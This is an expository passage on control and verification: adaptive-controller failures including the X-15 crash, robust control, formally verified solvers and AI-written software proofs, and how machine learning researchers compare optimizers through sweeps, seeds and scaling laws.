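An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains (the multipliers that turn measurements into actions) while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers were stable even if nobody knew the system's parameters. The proofs did require knowing the system's structure, in particular its relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between the input and the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no engineer knows the relative degree of a physical system, because every real system has fast dynamics that the model leaves out.

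They tested a controller designed for a first-order system, whose output approaches each new value along an exponential curve. Their simulated system had an additional lag, which acts on slow signals like a delay of about 0.13 seconds. The first-order model is stable for any positive feedback gain, and their equations imply that the system with the lag is stable for gains up to about 17. The lag would therefore have been harmless if the controller's gain had stayed fixed at its starting value of 0.65.

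The adaptation rule changes the gain at a rate proportional to the measured output times the error. This makes the Lyapunov proof work if the model is right. But a sinusoidal disturbance shows up in both the output and the error, and the gain keeps drifting because the product of two sine waves of the same frequency does not average to zero unless they are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. In one simulation, the output seemed to settle while the gain crept up for minutes, until the loop became unstable. The drift continues however small the disturbance is, but the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size. A disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause failure, so a short test would not reveal the problem.

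Commands can also cause instability. At 16.1 radians per second, the lagging system responds half a cycle late. When the command included a sine wave at that frequency, the output grew and the loop failed within 20 seconds, even though the gains were still well inside the range that suits a fixed controller. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did no visible harm.

In an earlier version of the 1985 paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. The 1985 paper limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published, and recommends them only with a known stable backup controller or some other safety net. In an accompanying commentary, Karl Johan Åström pointed to practical systems that already had such protections. When the command is constant, many different gains fit the data equally well, so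 disturbances can make the gains drift among these equivalent values. Engineers can add test signals to tell the gains apart, or switch adaptation off when the data contain too little information. Rohrs and colleagues thought test signals could help but would not always be enough, because the signals must be strong at low frequencies and the tolerable modelling error may still be tiny.

Later theorems relaxed the assumptions. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved robustness to neglected dynamics for linear systems whose states are all measurable, using an algorithm that keeps the gains within set bounds. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues used two algorithms, one that proposes a controller based on performance and another that accepts or rejects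 it based on how it behaved when last used.

### The loss of the third X-15

The most famous failure of an adaptive controller came before these proofs. The X-15 rocket plane made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968, and the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how the controller raised its gains until the control signal began to oscillate in the frequency range where instability was likely, then lowered them. This kept the gains as high as the aircraft could tolerate in both thick air and near-vacuum, and engineers did not have to prepare tables of settings. The rule was sensible but had no stability proof. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

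On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls at 85,000 feet. The aircraft's heading began to drift and was 15 degrees off at the peak altitude of 266,000 feet. The aircraft kept turning until it was descending at right angles to its flight path, then went into a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but was left upside down in a Mach 4.7 dive. The MH-96 then entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

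Dydek and colleagues, who describe this sequence of events, simulated the flight assuming that the electrical disturbance had made one of the wing control surfaces 80 per cent less effective. The simulation reproduced the drift, the dive and the limit cycle, but not the recovery from the spin. They concluded that the aircraft's dynamics had moved too far from those the controller was designed for, so adjusting its gains could not compensate. The rule u = −0.7x fails in a similar way after an 80 per cent loss, because the multiplier becomes 1.2 − 0.14 = 1.06, which is above 1.

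They then designed an adaptive controller with a stability proof that allows for weakened controls and limited surface travel. It completed the simulated manoeuvre, and they claimed that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have been safe. A simulation of one assumed failure, of a kind the controller was built to handle, is weak evidence for that claim. They also had no recorded flight data from the crash. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and found a wider set of causes. Electrical, flight control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and oversights in the design of the cockpit interface contributed. A better controller might have let Adams recover from the dive, but it would not have fixed the instrument failures.

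### Putting the uncertainty inside the theorem

Robust control, which developed largely in the 1980s, replaces the single system model with a set of models and requires a proof of stability for all of them. Suppose the control action in the running example can lose up to 80 per cent of its strength, so that m lies between 0.2 and 1. The rule u = −2x gives a multiplier of −0.8 at full strength and 0.8 at one-fifth strength, so V = x² falls by at least 36 per cent per step for every m in this range.

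The robust rule corrects deviations more slowly in ordinary conditions. At full strength, it overshoots the target at every step and removes only a fifth of the deviation each time, so 11 per cent remains after ten steps, compared with 0.1 per cent under −0.7x. A fixed rule can also tolerate only limited uncertainty. If the loss can reach 91 per cent, no rule of the form u = −kx is stable over the whole range.

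A neglected lag needs a different description, because no value of a or m can represent it. Engineers instead set a bound W on the relative error of the model at each frequency. Let T be the size of the closed loop's response to a command of that frequency, as the model predicts it, so that T = 1 means the output swings as widely as the command. If the loop is stable for the model and the neglected dynamics are themselves stable, the real loop is stable whenever

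T × W < 1

at every frequency. This is a form of the small-gain theorem: an error that shrinks on each trip round the loop can't build up.

For the system that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, the model's relative error is 13 per cent at 1 radian per second, 60 per cent at 5, and over 100 per cent above about 10.7. A controller can follow slow commands closely, but above 10.7 radians per second the condition requires T to be below 1. Where the relative error could reach 500 per cent (W = 5), the loop may respond with at most a fifth of the commanded swing. Engineers therefore have to use slower control when they know the fast dynamics poorly.

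In model predictive control, guarding against a wider range of models reduces the set of starting points the controller can handle. A planner that must work for every a up to 1.25 has to exclude all starting points beyond 4, even when a is actually 1.2 and recovery is possible from any point below 5. Engineers choose the range of models by judgement, based on test data and experience. If it is too narrow, the real system may fall outside it, and if it is too wide, the controller is needlessly cautious on every normal run. Adaptive control remains appealing because a controller that can estimate how much strength its actuators have left does not need to act as though they had lost most of it.

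## Proving that the code matches the method

Convergence and stability proofs do not cover the program the flight computer runs. Tests catch many programming mistakes, but only a proof about the program itself can rule them out for every input.

### Contracts and loop invariants

Proofs about programs often use Hoare triples, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A triple consists of a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition. It is valid if the postcondition holds after the code runs whenever the precondition held before. For example, these lines use gradient descent to minimise 5x², whose slope is 10x:

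```
k = 0
while k < 10:
    x = x - 0.05 * (10 * x)
    k = k + 1
```

The precondition is that x starts between −8 and 8, and the postcondition is that x ends within 0.01 of the minimum at zero. A test run from x = 8 ends at about 0.0078, but a few test runs leave most starting points untested.

A proof about a loop needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Here it is

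|x| ≤ 8 / 2ᵏ

At the start k is 0, so the invariant follows from the precondition. Each pass halves x and adds 1 to k, which halves both sides of the invariant, so it still holds. When the loop stops, k is 10, so |x| is at most 8/1,024, which is below 0.01. If the programmer had typed 0.5 instead of 0.05, each pass would multiply x by −4, and the proof that a pass preserves the invariant would fail.

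This invariant is the algorithm's convergence bound, tied to a counter in the code. Once someone has written it down, software can do much of the checking. For C programs, engineers can write the conditions as comments in a notation called ACSL. A tool called Frama-C turns them into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic prover.

### A solver with a contract

Davy, Feron and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control*, did this for an interior-point solver for linear programmes. The solver stays inside the permitted region by means of a barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as a point approaches an edge. It minimises

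t × cost + barrier

With t = 0, only the barrier counts, and the minimum is a point near the middle of the region. As t grows, the objective counts for more, and the minimum moves towards the optimum along a curve called the central path. Each pass of the loop raises t a little and then takes one Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation. Newton steps are reliable only close to the path, so t must not rise too fast.

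The contract for the main function requires a starting point that is feasible and close to the middle. It ensures that the final point is feasible and that its cost is within ε of the optimum. The loop has three invariants:

1. the current point is feasible;
2. it is within a distance β of the central path, measured relative to the curvature of the barrier;
3. t is above a lower limit that grows by a fixed percentage per pass.

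The third invariant lets the code generator calculate the number of passes in advance. It can then replace the usual "repeat until accurate enough" loop with one of known length, so the program always finishes.

At first the automatic prover, Alt-Ergo, failed on most of the contracts. The researchers worked out a proof for one problem, broke it into many small lemmas, and extended their code generator to write those lemmas along with the C code. They also put every matrix operation in its own function with its own contract. Alt-Ergo then proved every contract and lemma, apart from the axioms the team had chosen to assume. This took about two minutes for problems with three variables and nine constraints. A problem of size 5 × 33 needed a time limit of 500 seconds for its slowest group of goals. These problems are tiny compared with a landing path that has 30 time steps and a dozen variables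 at each step, or 360 variables in total.

The proof treats the program's numbers as exact real numbers, so it does not account for rounding. Davy and colleagues also assumed that the routine for solving linear equations was sound, that the formulas for the barrier's slope and curvature were right, and that several theorems from Yurii Nesterov's textbook on optimisation held. They acknowledged that all these axioms are potential flaws.

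One of the textbook theorems does appear to be wrong as printed in the paper. It limits the distance from the optimal cost to

(1/t) × (1 + (β + 1)β / (1 − β))

The paper requires β to be below about 0.38, so the formula's limit on the error is never more than 1.86/t. For the problem of minimising x + y with x and y between 0 and 1, the point on the central path at t = 100 is about (0.0099, 0.0099). Its objective value is 0.0198 above the optimum, but the formula allows at most 0.0186. In Nesterov's version, the number of constraints (four here) replaces the first 1 in the bracket and its square root replaces the 1 in (β + 1), which gives a limit of at least 0.04. A solver that uses the printed formula can therefore stop too early and return a less accurate answer than its contract specifies. The prover can approve every goal without detecting this, because it takes the axioms as given.

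The method also excludes solvers that pass through infeasible points, such as Jang and Lee's, which can certify that a problem is infeasible.

### Rounding errors in the proof

Computers round the result of almost every operation. In the gradient descent example, 0.05 has no exact binary form, so a pass may leave slightly more than half of x and slightly break the invariant. A looser invariant, |x| ≤ 8 × 0.501ᵏ, leaves ample room for rounding and still keeps the final value to at most 0.00797.

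Cohen and colleagues applied a similar idea to the ellipsoid method, which keeps the optimum inside a shrinking ellipsoid. They chose this slow method over interior-point methods because it is very hard to guarantee the numerical accuracy of methods that use second derivatives. The proof needs three numbers: the radius R of a ball that contains the feasible region, the radius r of a ball that fits inside it, and an upper limit V on how much the cost varies across it. With n variables and a target accuracy of ε, the solver needs about

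2n(n + 1) × ln(RV / rε)

passes. With ten variables, R/r = 100 and V/ε = 1,000, that is 2,533. The argument is about volume. After that many passes, the ellipsoid is smaller than the set of points within ε of the optimum, so some cut must have removed one of those points. A cut only removes points that are infeasible or no better than the centre of the ellipsoid at that moment. That centre was therefore within ε of the optimum, and the program keeps the best centre it has found.

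Rounding can shift an ellipsoid slightly, so that the optimum falls outside it. The modified algorithm therefore widens each new ellipsoid by a factor λ. This factor must be small enough that the ellipsoids still shrink, which means below about 1.0045 with ten variables. Rounding errors are normally far smaller than that, but they grow if the ellipsoid becomes very long and thin, so the numerical analysis also has to control its shape. The same gap between real and floating-point arithmetic affects tools that verify neural networks.

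Cohen and colleagues also covered the sequence of problems that a predictive controller solves as it replans and applied their framework to a helicopter with three degrees of freedom. They suggest using the ellipsoid method for systems where safety matters more than performance.

Errors can also enter before the solver starts, when software rewrites a problem into the standard form that the solver accepts. CvxLean, which Alexander Bentkamp, Ramon Fernández Mir and Jeremy Avigad presented in 2023, requires a proof for this step. It works inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks proofs step by step. Suppose a problem has the constraint xy ≥ 1. Taking logarithms gives ln x + ln y ≥ 0, which is convex, but the two constraints are equivalent only if x and y are positive. The point (−2, −3) satisfies the first constraint, but its coordinates have no real logarithms. Lean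 rejects the rewriting until it has a proof that both variables are positive. CvxLean then passes the problem to an ordinary solver that has not been proved correct, so it covers the rewriting, which the other two projects leave out, but not the solver, which they cover.

### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known evidence about the effort and value of such proofs comes from outside the field of control. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that the C code of seL4, an operating system kernel, meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had around 200,000. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. That is about two lines of verified code per person per working day. The proof exposed more than 140 bugs that testing had missed.

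Those bugs show that the proof work exposed real faults, but not that verified software is more reliable in use than ordinary software. A 2011 study by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr is closer to a fair comparison. They compiled randomly generated C programs with 11 compilers and looked for crashes and for compiled versions of the same program that gave different results. They reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine-level code it produces behaves as the C source requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification.

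The errors the study found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover, or in the proof's description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers inside certain instructions. Six years of processor time spent on testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, whereas every other compiler had bugs in its optimisation stages. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than its rivals, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong, but the study ran the same tests on verified and unverified code and found a large difference in bugs.

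### Bugs in verified systems

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for remaining failures in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers cooperate to store data or process requests. They found 16 bugs. Some made servers crash or return wrong results to clients, which the proofs were supposed to prevent.

All 16 bugs were in the trusted base, which is everything that a proof assumes is correct: the specification, the system model, the proof checker and the hardware. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network, the disk and the operating system. For example, Verdi's layer encoded requests in a way that let a client insert extra commands into a request. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

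Together with the compiler study, this suggests that machine-checked proofs work very well on the code they cover, and that the remaining bugs are mostly in the parts of the system around it. A control engineer who adopts a verified solver should therefore focus testing on the code that reads the sensors, fills in the solver's matrices and sends the result to the engine.

### Machine learning software

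Training code is harder to test than a compiler because the effect of a bug often looks like ordinary poor performance. If a bug lowers a network's accuracy by two percentage points, the developers may blame the data or the step size. Florian Tambon and colleagues went through 1,168 reported issues with Keras and TensorFlow, two widely used machine learning libraries, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs, which made programs behave incorrectly without showing an error message.

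Ordinary variation makes such losses harder to spot. Hung Viet Pham and colleagues reported in 2020 that repeated training runs with the same settings produced networks whose accuracy differed by as much as 10.8 percentage points. When they also fixed every source of deliberate randomness, accuracy still differed by up to 2.9 points. Much of the remaining variation comes from rounding, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order can change between runs or between chips.

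The same effect appears when a trained network is in use. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, with a setting that always picks the most likely next word, and got 80 different replies. The server processed requests in batches, and the batch size changed the order in which it added numbers. When they rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. The original code violated no written specification, because nobody had specified the order of the additions.

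Some parts of machine learning software have a precise specification. For example, a training program should compute the gradient of the loss correctly. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill proved in Lean that their system, Certigrad, computes random estimates of the gradient that are correct on average. Certigrad trained a network on MNIST at close to TensorFlow's speed. The proof assumed that numbers were exact reals and that the ordinary library used for matrix arithmetic was correct.

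SampCert, from 2025, has the narrower task of generating the random noise for differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published statistics. The Lean project (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division uses SampCert in a data-sharing service, and that it is more than twice as fast as a conventional library for one common type of noise. Its trusted base, the part assumed correct without proof, includes the tool that extracts the deployed code from Lean.

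For large language models, proofs have so far been used to establish which network produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that attaches a cryptographic certificate to each reply, so customers can check that the provider has not switched to a cheaper model. The team proved in Lean that a slow reference checker accepts only statements covered by its soundness theorem. People would normally use a faster C++ checker, which has no such proof but agreed with the reference on every test. Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol.

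The program that creates the certificates has not been proved correct either. Like the multipliers for a linear programme, a certificate can be sound regardless of how it was produced, but a bug in the program could still prevent valid replies from getting one. Checking a reply of about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) takes 17 seconds, and producing the certificates requires about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as generating the replies alone. A valid certificate identifies the network that produced a reply, but the reply may still be wrong.

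### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, software proofs were expensive mainly because they took so much of experts' time. Language models have lowered that expense sharply, because they can write a proof, submit it to a proof assistant and try again if the assistant rejects it. A wrong attempt wastes only computing time. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, in 125,000 lines of proof. The estimated cost was a few dollars per line of program code, with wide variation. The seL4 team needed about half a working day per line, but a kernel is a different kind of program, and cryptographic standards already define precisely what the code should compute. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents moved CompCert's proofs to Lean in six weeks. The original took around six person-years,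 but the agents could start from its definitions and arguments.

The largest project so far covers libraries that many other programs depend on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, reports that the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into specifications that cover all inputs up to a limit.

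EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Because the proofs concern machine code for RISC-V processors, the compiler need not be trusted, but the models of the processor and of Linux must be, as must Rocq, the proof assistant that checked the result. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the guarantee covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their own library code. The same article lists some of the bugs found, including one in an image decoder. Triggering that bug takes about 64 megabytes of input and over 2 gigabytes of memory, so few random tests would reach it.

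Secondary accounts disagree about the length of the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. The length matters less than the property proved, which is weak, since an image decoder that turns every photograph upside down and exits normally would satisfy it. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) deals with such faults, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

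Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified a stronger property for a single target, the core of libsignal, which is the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports more than three million lines of Lean proof that extend to individual machine instructions. Libnanews' *Signal* gives a total of about 6.5 million. The theorems state that messages stay confidential, that each party can authenticate the other, and that certain protections survive if an attacker temporarily obtains some of the keys.

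The proofs assume that the basic cryptographic components work as specified and that about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description are correct. They do not cover the rest of the Signal app, other builds of the library or a phone that an attacker already controls. The verification took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), and human experts reviewed every specification. DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, and Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* adds that the team could build on earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. Verifying a new target may therefore take longer.

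### What people still have to check

Keles expects formal verification to be very useful but objects to the phrase "formally verified software". A proof assistant checks the proof, so people don't need to read it, but they still have to check the definitions, the system model and the proof assistant itself. A mistake in any of these can invalidate the result. He wants authors to state which properties they have proved of which program, and what they have assumed. Verifying compiled code helps, because a processor's instructions are probably simpler to describe than a programming language, but the model of the processor and the operating system is still large.

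Keles is also concerned about the volume of verified software. When a proof took years, its authors had a reputation to protect, reviewers studied the definitions, and other researchers built on the result. CompCert and seL4 went through all of this and, he notes, still had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and the number of people able to review specifications has not grown in proportion. The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs are a tiny fraction of the total, but three times the length of seL4's C code.

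Companies that have tried AI-written proofs report similar experiences. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs. In Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the proof about a payment rule at first covered only a model of the checks, and the team later proved that the actual C++ function matched the model. A reader who saw only the first result could easily have mistaken it for a proof about the running software.

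The proof assistant is the easiest of these parts to check. Lean has had bugs, but only its small core, the kernel, needs to be right. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, so it is useful to check a proof with more than one.

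Specifications are harder to cross-check, but engineers can test them on faulty code. DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure, which shows that the specification rules out those two bugs. Testing more deliberate faults would give better evidence, though it still wouldn't cover every possible fault. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind opposes letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to letting candidates set their own exam.

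Some software has no complete specification to review. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because engineers can define what a good engine does, but the quality of a seat depends partly on taste.

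## How machine learning practice finds what works

Trial and error does not require a complete specification, and in machine learning it follows a fairly standard procedure.

### Changing one thing at a time

Developers rarely design a training run from scratch. They start with a working recipe (a network layout, data and hyperparameters) and change one part of it. One example is the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, which *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes. Entrants compete to train a language model to a target loss in the shortest time, using the same hardware and a standard text collection. The records are public, so anyone can start from an earlier entry.

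If a changed recipe reaches the target sooner, the change helped in that recipe. If it takes longer, the new part may still be better, because earlier entrants chose the other settings to suit the part it replaced. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* proposes a variant of the training algorithm Muon, and acknowledges that some of its comparisons used settings heavily tuned for Muon.

A fair trial therefore needs a hyperparameter sweep, in which researchers train many copies with different settings. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, did this for eleven training algorithms. They swept eight settings of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Trying five values of each setting in every combination would take 390,625 runs, so they varied one setting at a time and kept a new value if it lowered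 the loss by more than 0.003. In one sweep on a small language model, the loss started at 3.298. Doubling the warm-up (the opening period in which the step size grows) brought it to 3.282, and halving the batch size brought it to 3.263. After that, no single change made a significant difference.

A sweep that varies one setting at a time can miss improvements that need two changes at once. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, which usually allow larger steps. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that doubles the step size when the batch size quadruples. Someone who quadruples the batch size but leaves the step size alone may wrongly conclude that small batches are better.

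An ablation removes or weakens one component to find out how much it contributes. The optimizer Muon, for example, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and uses five rounds of matrix multiplication to make the update about equally strong in every direction, whereas the optimizer Adam rescales the update to each weight separately. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) cut the five rounds to three, which reduced training time by 22 per cent and raised the loss, averaged over the run, by only 0.74 per cent. They ran this test once, on one small model. A component's effect can also depend on the task. When the same researchers added a component to Muon, it improved results on three of their four tasks but raised the test loss on the fourth by 11.7 per cent.

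Ablations often don't show why a component matters. Weight decay helps, for example, but many weight matrices in a modern language model sit next to a normalising step, so multiplying one by a constant barely changes the output. The benefit therefore can't come simply from having small weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) build on earlier theory that weight decay works by controlling how fast a matrix changes direction. A sideways step of length 1 turns an arrow of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but an arrow of length 20 by only about 3. The researchers replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which fixes the size of each matrix and of each update, and models learned faster.

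### Repeating the run

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training data, and changing it alone changes the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Peter Henderson and colleagues, showed how large this effect can be in reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards for its actions. Many papers of the time compared algorithms by how well they taught simulated bodies to run or swim. Henderson's team ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper Henderson's team had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own. Henderson's team also found that different programmers' versions of the same algorithm performed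 drastically differently with the same settings.

Trying many ideas makes it more likely that random variation will look like an improvement. Suppose scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and a developer tries 20 useless changes once each. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 1.9 points.

A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Researchers who repeat their runs can tell some real differences from noise. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments with three seeds each. On a programming test, models fine-tuned with AdamW averaged 18.3 per cent and those fine-tuned with Muon 17.5. The standard deviations were 2.8 and 2.0, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference. On mathematics problems, Muon averaged 20.7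 per cent and AdamW 16.7, with standard deviations of about 1, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance. The three seeds covered only the fine-tuning. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, costs far more, and developers can seldom afford to repeat a large pretraining run.

### Predicting the large run

Since they may get only one attempt at the large run, developers try to predict it from small ones. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. When researchers plot this loss against the amount of computation C, the points often lie close to a scaling law such as

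loss = k / C^α

where k and α come from the fit. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite published estimates of α as low as 0.05. Suppose a small run ends with a loss of 3.00. With 100 times as much computation, the formula divides the loss by 100^0.05, or 1.26, which gives 2.38. The typical probability of the right next token rises from 5.0 to 9.3 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

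Because the curve is so flat, small errors matter. If α were 0.06, the predicted loss would be 2.28. Using the curve to estimate computation from loss is riskier still, because a 2 per cent lower loss would otherwise take about 50 per cent more computation. (Qiu and colleagues give 40 per cent, from a linear approximation.) A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore create the appearance of a large difference in efficiency.

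The formula also can't hold forever, because it would eventually predict a loss near zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Many fits therefore add a floor to the loss. For a model with 130 million parameters (weights), Wen, Dang and colleagues fitted a floor of 3.079 with Muon and 3.065 with Muon plus Hyperball. If these fits are right, no amount of extra data would bring that model's loss below the floor for the method used.

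A model's loss is an average over text similar to the test text, so even a correct prediction of it doesn't show whether the model can add large numbers or follow an instruction. In the largest models that Wen, Hall and colleagues trained, with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but a slightly lower average score on ten tests of language and reasoning (66.98 compared with 67.15).

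Scaling laws have still guided expensive decisions well. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted scaling laws to more than 400 smaller training runs and concluded that developers were making models too large and training them on too little data. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used roughly the same computation but had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much data.

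### What remains of a claimed speed-up

Wen, Hall and colleagues list papers that report training language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast with new algorithms as with AdamW, and in one case 3 times as fast. They attribute much of the reported speedup to weak baselines. Several of the papers had copied AdamW's step size from the published recipe for GPT-3. Tuning that one setting for a model with 100 million parameters made AdamW up to twice as fast. An algorithm no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast if its inventors had tuned only their own settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) adds that researchers can also bias the comparison against a new algorithm by testing it with settings that suit AdamW.

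With equal tuning, no algorithm was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, meaning that AdamW would need at most 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

The AlgoPerf competition measured training time instead. Its main contest gave each entry five attempts to find good settings for each of eight tasks, all on identical machines (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Neural Network Training*). The organisers repeated the process five times with new seeds and took the median. The winner used Shampoo, which like Muon works on whole matrices, and was about 28 per cent faster on average than a tuned baseline. It was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and no entry reached the target on every task.

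These results consistently show a modest advantage for matrix-based algorithms, at least on models small enough to tune thoroughly. Researchers disagree more about larger models. Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would end up slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, found Muon consistently ahead on models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, but they used much more data per parameter and batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW's performance deteriorates.

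Part of the disagreement is about what counts as equal tuning when a full sweep would take too much compute. Qiu and colleagues used formulas to adjust the step size and weight decay to the width of the network. Muon's speed-up then stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it disappeared quickly when they scaled the settings incorrectly. The decline that Wen, Hall and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from their settings, although a full sweep of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters improved on their predicted settings by no more than 0.003. Using Hyperball raised the speed-up at that size from about 10 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent, which also suggests that the settings played a part. Khona and colleagues chose step sizes by matching the typical size of the updates across algorithms, but Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for Muon.

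Batch size and training length can change the ranking too. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. MARS, a variant of AdamW, was among their best performers, but Wen, Hall and colleagues found it slower than Muon. Wen's team thinks the results differ mainly because Semenov's team did most of its tuning with much smaller batches, in which the gradients are noisier and MARS's averaging helps more.

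Finally, an algorithm that needs less data may need more time. Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks, with five seeds each. When both algorithms trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But Muon's updates were slow in the basic version of the software, so it processed less than half as much data per second as AdamW. When both trained for the same amount of time, AdamW was ahead on both language models. Better software would narrow this gap, and the researchers claim nothing about larger models.

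### Checking the tests

All these comparisons depend on test sets, and researchers have reused some of them for many years. Repeatedly keeping whatever scores best on the same images may produce methods that fit the peculiarities of those images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested for this effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They gathered new test images for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the ranking of the classifiers mostly held, and improvements on the old test corresponded to even larger improvements on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test, the improvements on the new one should have been smaller.

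More likely, the new images were slightly harder. The team also built an easier version from images whose labels most annotators had agreed on. On that version, the 11 best classifiers had the right label among their top five guesses only 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points less often, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. Accuracy therefore depends on small choices in how researchers collect the images, while the ranking of classifiers is more dependable.

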